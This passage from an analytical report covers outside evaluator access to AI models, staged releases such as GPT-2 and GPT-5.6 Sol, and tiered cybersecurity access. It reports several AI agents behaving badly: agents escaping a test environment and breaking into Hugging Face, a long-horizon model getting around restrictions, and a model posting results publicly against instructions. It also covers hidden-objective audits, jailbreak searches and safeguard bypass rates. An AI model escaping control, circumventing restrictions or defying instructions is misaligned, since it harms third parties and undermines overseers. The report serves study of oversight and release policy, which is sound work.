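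Bucknall and Trager interviewed researchers about the access their work required. Some needs were modest, such as control over how the model samples its next token. Interviews are a good way to find obstacles that an experiment with fixed access levels would miss. They are weaker evidence of how much the research would improve with deeper access, since the people who ask for it have rarely had the chance to compare working with and without it.

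*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, provides a more direct comparison. It describes an auditing game in which teams tried to work out a language model's hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team with only API access did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result does not show how much the weights would have helped without the data. Goyal and colleagues also cite a study in which deception detectors that read a model's internals did only slightly better than those that read its outputs. Deeper access seems to help most when the outputs lack the relevant evidence, but an evaluator may not know in advance whether they do.

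### What evaluators are supposed to receive

The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Appropriate can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, but the Code does not specify what any of these involve. Charnock and colleagues propose three corresponding access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

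| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Sampling, including from a version without refusal training; the model's written reasoning; switching filters off | Broad topics in the training data; standing instructions to the model; summary claims about internal tests; how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
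| AL2, "the state of the art" | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; sampling controls; log-probabilities; responses of the filters | Tool settings; detailed methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own objective; direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Exceptional gains in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

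Even AL1 gives an evaluator much more access than a paying customer gets. A customer who asks for help with a weapon sees a refusal and cannot tell whether the model is capable of providing that help. An evaluator can test this with a version that does not refuse.

The match with the Code is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation. They based it on public information about what companies had provided by January 2026, and they expect the levels to change. They think developers could already offer AL2, since remote access and confidentiality agreements would address most of the risk. They found no case of an outside evaluator testing a closed model with white-box access.

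The clearest shortfall was time. Outside evaluators had only about a week to test Claude Sonnet 4, and about a week for Sonnet 4.5, instead of 20 business days. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with less than three weeks usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones, so they often find only the obvious problems. But during a longer evaluation the developer may keep changing the model, so the version it releases may be rather different from the one the evaluators tested.

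Evaluators also have to take some information on trust. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could trust that statement only as much as it could trust OpenAI. The manipulation experiment isolates this weakness, since more evidence of the same kind does not help if the developer can choose what to report.

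Charnock and colleagues tie the levels mainly to how much a model's capabilities have grown. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that the question under study matters at least as much. AL3 would add little to a simple test for bias, even on the most capable model. AL1 might not be enough for a small update if the evaluator has reason to doubt the developer's reports. Charnock and colleagues allow for this by letting companies mix levels across model access, information and time.

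### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of a July 2026 incident shows how uneven outside access can be. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

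Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation and describe its other limits. The researchers had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI in advance and could not go beyond them. They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

The researchers read records that no outsider would normally see, but they could not query the model, as an ordinary customer can. Cen and Alur consider such querying the minimum for an audit. Investigators can learn a lot about a past event from records alone, but without the model the researchers could not rerun the situation to test their explanation of why the agents behaved as they did.

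They also had more material than they could read. They acknowledge in their report that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement was much worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. More records would have helped the team little without more time or better tools to analyse them.

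In October, METR said that evaluators running their own experiments on unreleased models would ideally instead have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works temporarily inside a company, with access to its staff and systems. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, pledged to bring in such evaluators. Later that month, executives of six companies signed a White House document. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the document included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The commitments are voluntary.

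Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe training and speak with staff. It first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for access, reporting and funding were not settled, and said it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

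Deeper access is of limited use to the public if evaluators cannot report what they find. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications in early October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to it. OpenAI said it does not ask to approve the full text and only redacts confidential information.

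The companies have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who moves from one company to another could take secrets with them. But the details a company most wants to protect may be the same ones readers need to judge a risk. Deeper access makes this conflict worse, because more of what the evaluator learns is confidential.

In October OpenAI also dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs are likely to tell an evaluator less, and deeper access to the model would not make up for that.

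### What OpenAI has granted so far

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The company gave each one a different task and different access.

| Assessor | What it examines | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, saved versions from training, training data, monitoring records and selected staff |
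| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the models' internals | What OpenAI calls "deep access" to internal models and systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards desired behaviour | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and selected staff |

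Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, which is much deeper access than a week with the API. Outsiders from Goodfire will study the internals of a leading closed model, although their work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's public statement that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

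As the word "some" indicates, this programme offers less than the employee-level access Altman pledged. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. The story, carried by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), adds that Apollo's team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

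The work also covers less than an employee would see. OpenAI noted that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a serious omission, because such a check depends on seeing how people inside the company make decisions, which even full access to the model's weights and activations would not show.

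The publication terms are better than the access terms in some ways. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo regards this right to explain the limits of its work as essential, and the right protects readers from mistaking a narrow assessment for a full one.

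Better access would not remove every limit on what these assessments can establish. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about situations outside the test. Probes that failed on unfamiliar lies are a small example of this problem. With employee-level access, evaluators could study more situations, including how models behave in daily use at the company, but they would still need a way to generalise from those situations to new ones.

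The first assessments are short enough for OpenAI and the assessors to revise the terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. The two organisations intend to follow it with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover more models and give Transluce deeper access to OpenAI's tests, as well as information on how the results affect decisions to release a model.

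## What can be learned by releasing a model in stages?

Outside evaluators can only test for problems they think of, and they rarely have much time. Once a model is in ordinary use, people give it tasks that nobody planned for and connect it to software that no evaluator had. A staged release lets a developer observe some of this use before everyone has the model. The developer gives a small group access, then uses what it observes to decide whether to admit more people, wait, or withdraw access.

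### How a staged release works

Before the first stage, the developer has to decide who gets access first, what to monitor, what evidence would justify wider access, what would be a reason for returning to an earlier stage, and who will make those decisions. The table shows a hypothetical plan for a model that writes software and runs on the developer's own servers.

| Stage | Group | What the developer monitors | Evidence needed to widen access | Reason to go back |
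|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 employees | Actions outside the assigned task | A month of daily use, with a fix for every serious incident | The model gets past a restriction |
| 2 | 20 outside companies | Legitimate requests that the safeguards block; flaws that the companies report | Safeguards block fewer than 2% of legitimate requests | A tester finds a reliable way around the safeguards |
| 3 | 3,000 approved customers | Signs of misuse, including accounts working together | Three months with no more misuse than the previous model had | Misuse causes serious harm |
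| 4 | The public | The same, plus new kinds of misuse | None, as this is the last stage | The same |

Employees get access first because the developer can supervise them closely and investigate every failure. But they know how the model is supposed to behave and may avoid requests it handles badly. Outside companies give it less familiar work.

A developer should need less evidence to return to an earlier stage than to move to the next one. Finding one reliable way around the safeguards is enough to justify a pause, because a week's delay usually does less harm than a serious attack. A month without trouble at 20 companies is much weaker evidence that the next 3,000 customers will cause none. The developer should write these conditions down in advance, as Kembery and Reed recommend. It can return to an earlier stage only while the model stays on its own servers.

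How long a stage should last depends on what the developer is looking for. Wrongly blocked requests show up within days, but a disinformation campaign may take months to organise. Solaiman found no standard time frame for staged releases, and noted that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

The developer normally decides when to move to the next stage and picks the first users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that testers may fear losing their early access if they share unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users, which could also bring in a wider range of uses than the developer would think of. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, describe safety engineering as a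 loop that continues after a product is on the market. They think the hardest step is judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and that the developer's engineers and managers should not make this judgement alone because it is partly moral.

### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-documented staged release is GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It therefore released the model's four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest.

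| Month in 2019 | Model size | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A first report on what it had learned |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

These stages changed the model but not the audience, since anyone could download the weights each time. OpenAI therefore had to judge each larger model partly from experience with smaller ones, and it could delay the next release but not withdraw an earlier one.

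*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that between stages, OpenAI searched for misuse and worked with four universities and institutes. Some partners received the larger models early under contract, and others could sample from them through a secure interface. The standard contract allowed only research. Partners had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send it any paper 30 days before submitting the paper to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

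Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed fake news written by GPT-2. They had the model continue a real *New York Times* story and picked the best results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66% of the time. The 774-million and 1.5-billion models reached about 75%, similar to real articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. This gave OpenAI reason to expect that releasing the 1.5-billion model, the last in the series, would add relatively little to the danger of fake news.

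Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and the model quickly learned to produce text consistent with each ideology. Fine-tuning also made the model's text much harder for an existing detector to recognise.

OpenAI's own early, simple detector identified text from the largest model with 74% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. By November, a better one reached about 95%. However, accuracy depended on how the user sampled from the model, and fine-tuning was another way to evade detection.

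OpenAI also watched online forums where people organised disinformation and harassment. It found people discussing misuse, but they seemed to understand little of the technology, and there was almost no sign that they were building anything. Interest had fallen by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the early interest to press coverage of the announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have attracted some of the people it was worried about.

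The monitoring was better at finding amateurs than professionals. Solaiman and colleagues admit they could not rule out misuse by states or skilled criminals, who rarely plan on public forums, and they knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The "minimal evidence of misuse" that OpenAI cited for the last release therefore showed little about whether intelligence agencies were misusing the model, though it was reasonable evidence about spammers.

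### Criticism of the GPT-2 release

Other researchers disputed the delay at the time. A group that had built a similar model, GROVER, argued that the best detector of machine-written news is the model that wrote it, so developers should release strong models to help defenders. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this, because a detector based on a model that does not generate text did better than one based on GPT-2 at the same size.

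Replication by other groups was a bigger problem for the staged release of GPT-2 than criticism was. Students at two universities independently reproduced the model. One decided not to publish after talking to other researchers, but the group at Brown University released a similar model in August, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI acknowledged that withholding the original beyond November would have kept very little from motivated people. Before the announcement, it had not known how soon others would catch up, and it was largely unable to find out how far they had got.

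The nine months gave researchers time to study detection and bias before the largest model came out, but it is much less clear that they prevented any harm. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released all four models in February. The lack of visible misuse could mean either that the delay helped or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

### What a trial is worth

A trial is valuable because it can change a decision. Suppose that releasing a model is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1 (these numbers are invented). The expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so a developer that had to choose today should release it.

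Now suppose the developer can first run a reversible trial, which costs 2 and reveals whether the model is good or bad. The developer releases the model if it is good and cancels the release if it is bad, which yields 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 − 2 = 7. The trial is worth running if it costs less than 5, the expected loss it prevents.

Real trials miss some bad models. If *d* is the probability that the trial exposes a bad model, and it never raises a false alarm, the expected value is 9 − 5(1 − *d*) − 2, or 2 + 5*d*. At *d* = 0.4 this equals 4, the same as releasing the model immediately, so in this example a trial that catches fewer than 40% of bad models is worse than no trial. False alarms also reduce a trial's value. A trial that exposes every bad model but wrongly stops a third of the good ones has an expected value of 0.9 × ⅔ × 10 − 2 = 4, which is no better than no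 trial.

The developer may be able to repair a bad model instead of cancelling it. If repairs cost 4, a bad model becomes worth 6, and a perfectly reliable trial raises the expected value to 7.6.

If the developer ignores the result and releases the model anyway, the trial lowers the expected value from 4 to 2. Staging is also less useful when a full release is easy to reverse. If the developer could withdraw a bad model quickly enough to limit the loss to 10, an immediate release would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, more than the 7 expected with a perfect trial.

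### How little a quiet trial proves

A trial in which nothing goes wrong is easy to over-interpret. Suppose each of *n* users independently has the same probability *p* of causing a serious incident. The probability of no incidents is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%, which is roughly 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a trial without incidents would have less than a 5% chance of occurring.

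If none of 20 users has an incident, the exact upper bound on the incident rate is 13.9%, or about one incident for every seven users. With 3,000 users and no incidents, the bound falls to 0.1%. If the model were then released to 100 million people, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 100,000 incidents.

Small trials are much better at exposing common problems than rare ones. If a fault affects one user in ten, the chance that at least one of 20 users will encounter it is 88%. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is 2%.

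Users in a real trial are not independent of one another. A trial at twenty companies with 150 users each has 3,000 users, but colleagues often share the same software, security settings and type of work. If one company's settings prevent a failure, they prevent it for all 150 of its users. The trial therefore provides as much evidence as somewhere between 20 and 3,000 independent users would, and the developer may not know where in that range it falls.

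The bound also assumes that the trial users resemble the people who will get the model later. Vetted partners do not, because the developer chose them for being trustworthy. Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public would use the model to attack someone, so that a million users would include about 100 attackers. If vetting keeps all of them out, the trial will show no attacks whether or not the safeguards work, however many vetted users the developer adds.

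Who gets early access can also make a model look worse than it is. Security specialists send many requests that resemble attacks, so the safeguards may block them far more often than they would block the public.

### Two weeks with GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of partners a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time. The US government had asked OpenAI to limit the initial release and had approved the partners. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* puts their number at roughly 20 and says OpenAI had not named any of them. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

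OpenAI gave its own reason for releasing GPT‑5.6 Sol in phases. In the company's tests, the model found flaws in two web browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete attack by itself. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) acknowledges that such tests cannot capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

Two weeks with 20 organisations is enough to learn how the safeguards affect honest customers, which was one of the preview's stated aims. Automatic filters checked the model's output on cybersecurity and biology as it was generated. In higher-risk cases, they could pause the output while a larger model reviewed the conversation. OpenAI expected the filters to interrupt some legitimate work and wanted to know how often. A single busy customer can provide good evidence. If the filters block 100 of its 5,000 legitimate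 requests, the estimated rate is 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points if the requests are independent.

The preview could reveal very little about malicious users, because the government and OpenAI both had a chance to exclude them. Even if none of the 20 partners had a serious incident, the 13.9% bound would apply only to partners like them. Problems that build up slowly, or that appear when thousands of businesses connect a model to their own systems, also take more than 13 days to show up.

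OpenAI used other methods to test how well the safeguards would withstand attackers. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's A100 chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get past a model's safeguards in many different situations. Outside experts also tried to break the safeguards, and continued during the preview. A deliberate search can find a rare flaw much faster than ordinary use, so the 3/*n* bound does not apply to this work. But a failed search can't be used to estimate the rate of misuse, because the result depends on how skilled the searchers were.

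A preview therefore complements testing by experts, who look for weaknesses that customers would never exploit. It can show that the safeguards get in the way of customers, a problem attackers would never report. OpenAI said it kept a rapid-response process for new jailbreaks and added them to its tests, which suggests that it expected to keep finding them after release.

### When a trial finds something

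OpenAI learned much more from an earlier trial that went wrong, in which some of its staff used a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model behaved in ways the company's tests before deployment had missed. Older models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying and sometimes got around it.

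OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. The model got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so OpenAI trained it to retain them. OpenAI also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each looked harmless could together produce a result the user would not have approved. The monitor can stop the model and prompt the user to review the actions.

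OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than before. The company judged everything they missed to be low-severity and restored limited access under continued monitoring. When it published its account on 20 July, it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access.

This case has every part of a staged release: a small group of users, monitoring, a reason to go back, and evidence for trying again. It also shows why a bad result can be more informative than a period without incidents. A few incidents proved that the old tests had a gap, but a trial with so few users could not have ruled one out, however long it ran without problems.

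The evidence for restoring access was weaker than the evidence for pausing it. The replays covered situations OpenAI already knew about, so success in them does not show that the monitor will recognise a new kind of failure. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, which makes it harder to tell whether a better result came from the safeguards or from chance. OpenAI itself chose the situations, graded the results and decided whether to restore access. Keeping the restored access limited was a sensible response to these doubts.

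A small trial can still affect people outside it. In one, the model posted its results to a public programming contest against instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later records built on it. That did no great damage, but the consequences were more serious when agents that OpenAI was also testing broke into Hugging Face in July.

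Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had made this objection in general terms a year earlier. He told Fortune (2025) that gradual rollouts may expose the real world to harmful abilities before developers have dealt with them. The objection is a good reason to test before the first stage and to keep that stage well isolated. It is a weaker argument against staging, because a developer that skips the small group exposes everyone to the same failures at once.

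### Is staging only a delay?

A more sceptical view is that developers have already decided to release the model, and that the stages make the decision look more careful than it is. The GPT-5.6 Sol preview gives this view some support. On the first day, OpenAI was already planning general availability "in the coming weeks", and it named no result in its announcement that would change the plan. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Sam Altman did tell staff that wider release depended on the preview going well. But without stated conditions, outsiders cannot tell which results would have counted as going well.

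Google's releases this autumn followed a similar pattern. Playtech's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon, un model AI* reports that Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and widened access on 13 October. On 28 October, Google released its more capable successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, first to selected cyber defence specialists. Google said it would extend access as it assessed the safeguards, and Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* noted that it gave no date for a public release. On 10 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could use it.

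Argon, Carbon and GPT-5.6 Sol each spent 13 days in limited release. If the companies had decided when to end each limited release based on the evidence, the three periods would probably have differed in length. But three cases are too few to prove that the companies were following a timetable, and new evidence may have satisfied them each time.

Google presented evidence when it widened access to Carbon. Punto Informatico's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon disponibile per tutti* reports that Google claims the safeguards block 99% of offensive uses. This figure is hard to assess without knowing which attacks Google tried. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Google also reported that no attack succeeded in a test of hidden instructions, which attackers plant in material the model reads. If that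 test consisted of 100 independent attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

In late September, OpenAI held back the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model, because the model was not good enough at staying within the limits users had authorised. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a bad result can stop a launch, but OpenAI made it before the public release began, and companies may find it harder to halt a release after customers have started using the model.

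A delay can also be useful even if the developer learns nothing from it. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives early access to defenders such as governments, hospitals and telecommunications companies, so they can find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers have similar tools. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* reports Google's claim that Carbon's first users quickly found previously unknown vulnerabilities.

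OpenAI is taking the same approach with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. In November it gave the model to a few vetted customers and planned to extend access over the following weeks to all approved customers in its programme for advanced security work. According to company figures relayed in NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. They had also used it to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had begun to release fixes.

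These figures make the argument for giving defenders a head start much stronger than it was for GPT-2, when they had no comparable list of repairs. By the same figures, two weeks may be too short. If defenders find 100 flaws on the first day and can repair five a day, 35 remain after 13 days of repairs, and many users will not yet have installed the repairs for the other 65. The delay also helps less if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, as in Commey's comparison.

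The choice of first users depends on whether the early release is meant to give defenders a head start or to test how the public will use the model. For a head start, the developer should choose the people who maintain the most important software and give them as long as they need to make repairs before the wider release. For a test, it needs a varied group that resembles the public. Twenty security teams would be a poor sample for this, though they could do the defensive work well.

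## How are different users given different levels of access?

A staged release normally ends with everyone having the same access, but a developer can also offer several levels of access at once, so that a bank's security team can do things with a model that an anonymous customer cannot. The best-developed examples are in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need many of the same abilities. After repairing a flaw, a security team may test the repair by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. A criminal could use the same exploit against anyone who has not yet installed the repair.

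### How a developer builds a tier

Applicants first have to show who they are and what they want the model for. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number, and describes its security work. An ID makes an applicant traceable, which may deter some criminals, but it does not show what the applicant intends to do. A record of finding and reporting security flaws is better evidence of intent, though newcomers to the field do not have one.

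The developer then gives approved users either the same model with looser safeguards or a separate version. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced a variant of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about cybersecurity. OpenAI also loosens the safeguards on some of its ordinary models for approved users. Loosening filters is usually cheaper and easier to reverse. A specialised model may be better at the work, but the developer has to test another model and keep it from unapproved users.

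OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* illustrates the difference with a user who wants to check a repair and asks for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. If the user doesn't have trusted access, OpenAI's system may flag the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk and suggest applying to the programme, or the model may decline to write the exploit.

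Approval does not remove every safeguard. Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data in all its tiers. Approved OpenAI customers have the standard safeguards until they turn on the looser ones, so an employee who uses the model for ordinary programming can keep the standard ones.

Logging lets the developer compare what customers do with what they said they would do. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. The logs may describe unrepaired flaws, so they are worth stealing. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Anthropic plans to let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control.

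Developers need a way to change or end access after they grant it. OpenAI requires business customers to report any important change in the information they gave, and it can suspend them without a refund. It gave individuals already in its programme until 1 October 2026 to add a physical security key to their accounts or lose access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

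### Giving defenders an advantage

Some people advocate differential access, which means shaping access so that defenders gain more from a model than attackers do. They distinguish three strategies. For a model with modest abilities, the developer can promote access by releasing the model openly or by paying for defenders to try it. For a riskier model, the developer can manage access by vetting users and giving the most access to those who can use the model securely and whose work protects many other people. For the most dangerous models, such as one that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state, the developer can deny access by default and admit only a few defenders.

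Even under the last strategy, some defenders should get access to the model, because attackers may steal it, build their own, or use open-weight models that are not far behind. Defenders who have never worked with such a model would then be unprepared.

To choose between the strategies, the developer can rate the model's skill at different kinds of cyber task from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). If the model scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another, the developer should use the 5. The developer then considers how securely each defender could use the model and how many people depend on that defender.

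Proponents illustrate managed access with three sample tiers. Makers of operating systems and major security products get the full model with minimal safeguards, since one fix from such a company can protect millions of people. Smaller security firms, start-ups and independent researchers get a version with some safeguards relaxed. It might give them an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else gets the standard model.

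The developer should keep reassessing these tiers as models and defenders change. It could admit more organisations once they have repaired flaws and improved their security. It also has less reason to restrict a model when open-weight models can do the same things. This advice fits the calibration view, though a developer that changes strategy whenever a model reaches a certain skill level is also using thresholds.

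Giving users different levels of access works least well for schools, hospitals and water utilities. Criminals often attack these organizations, many of which lack the money or expertise to qualify for a powerful model or to use it well. One suggested remedy is for the model's owner to keep the model private and test the organizations' systems for them.

### Claude Mythos and the Cyber Verification Program

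In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the company later added around 150 more. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company did not release the model to everyone because that would have required safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to allow legitimate work, and it knew of no developer that had them.

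Anthropic later began offering one model under two names. Claude Fable is open to ordinary customers and has safeguards that block most cyber work. Claude Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to approved users. The two names help a company's administrators see which employees have the powerful version, but they can mislead people who read test results. If Fable refuses to write exploits in a test, readers can't conclude that Mythos would also refuse, even though the underlying model is the same. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models keep one name at every level of access, so testers have to say which level they used.

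Until October, a separate programme gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that the company was merging that programme with Glasswing. All three tiers of the merged programme include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
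| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, to test them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Also authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

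The higher tiers require more evidence. For Red Team Access, an organisation needs background checks on staff, devices it controls and limits on outgoing network traffic. Companies that test other people's systems can show a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one must be at least a year old and have two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. An applicant for Specialized Access must explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews the application together with the US government.

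Anthropic tested the safeguards on Opus 5.5 with ten challenges in which the model had to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. It made five attempts at each challenge in each of the following conditions, as Help Net Security reports:

| Access | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
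| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The safeguards in Defense Access stopped most attempts at work the tier does not permit, but 4 of 50 attempts (8%) succeeded, and a malicious user could try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, a user who made ten attempts would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. The true risk may be lower for most attacks, since the four successes could all have come from one or two easy challenges. The test also did not measure how often the safeguards block the defensive work the tier is meant for.

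In Red Team Access, the safeguards made practically no difference to the model's success on these challenges. It succeeded on 34 out of 50, or 68%, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives its success rate without safeguards as 67.6%. Anthropic still blocks some actions in this tier as they happen, such as deploying ransomware. For most other attacks, protection depends on choosing trustworthy users, keeping their accounts secure and noticing misuse.

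Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some partners. The 129,000 figure is strong evidence that partners used Mythos for defence. Judging what the additional access was worth would also require knowing how many flaws they would have found with the ordinary models. The flaws also have to be repaired before finding them protects anyone.

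### OpenAI's trusted-access programmes

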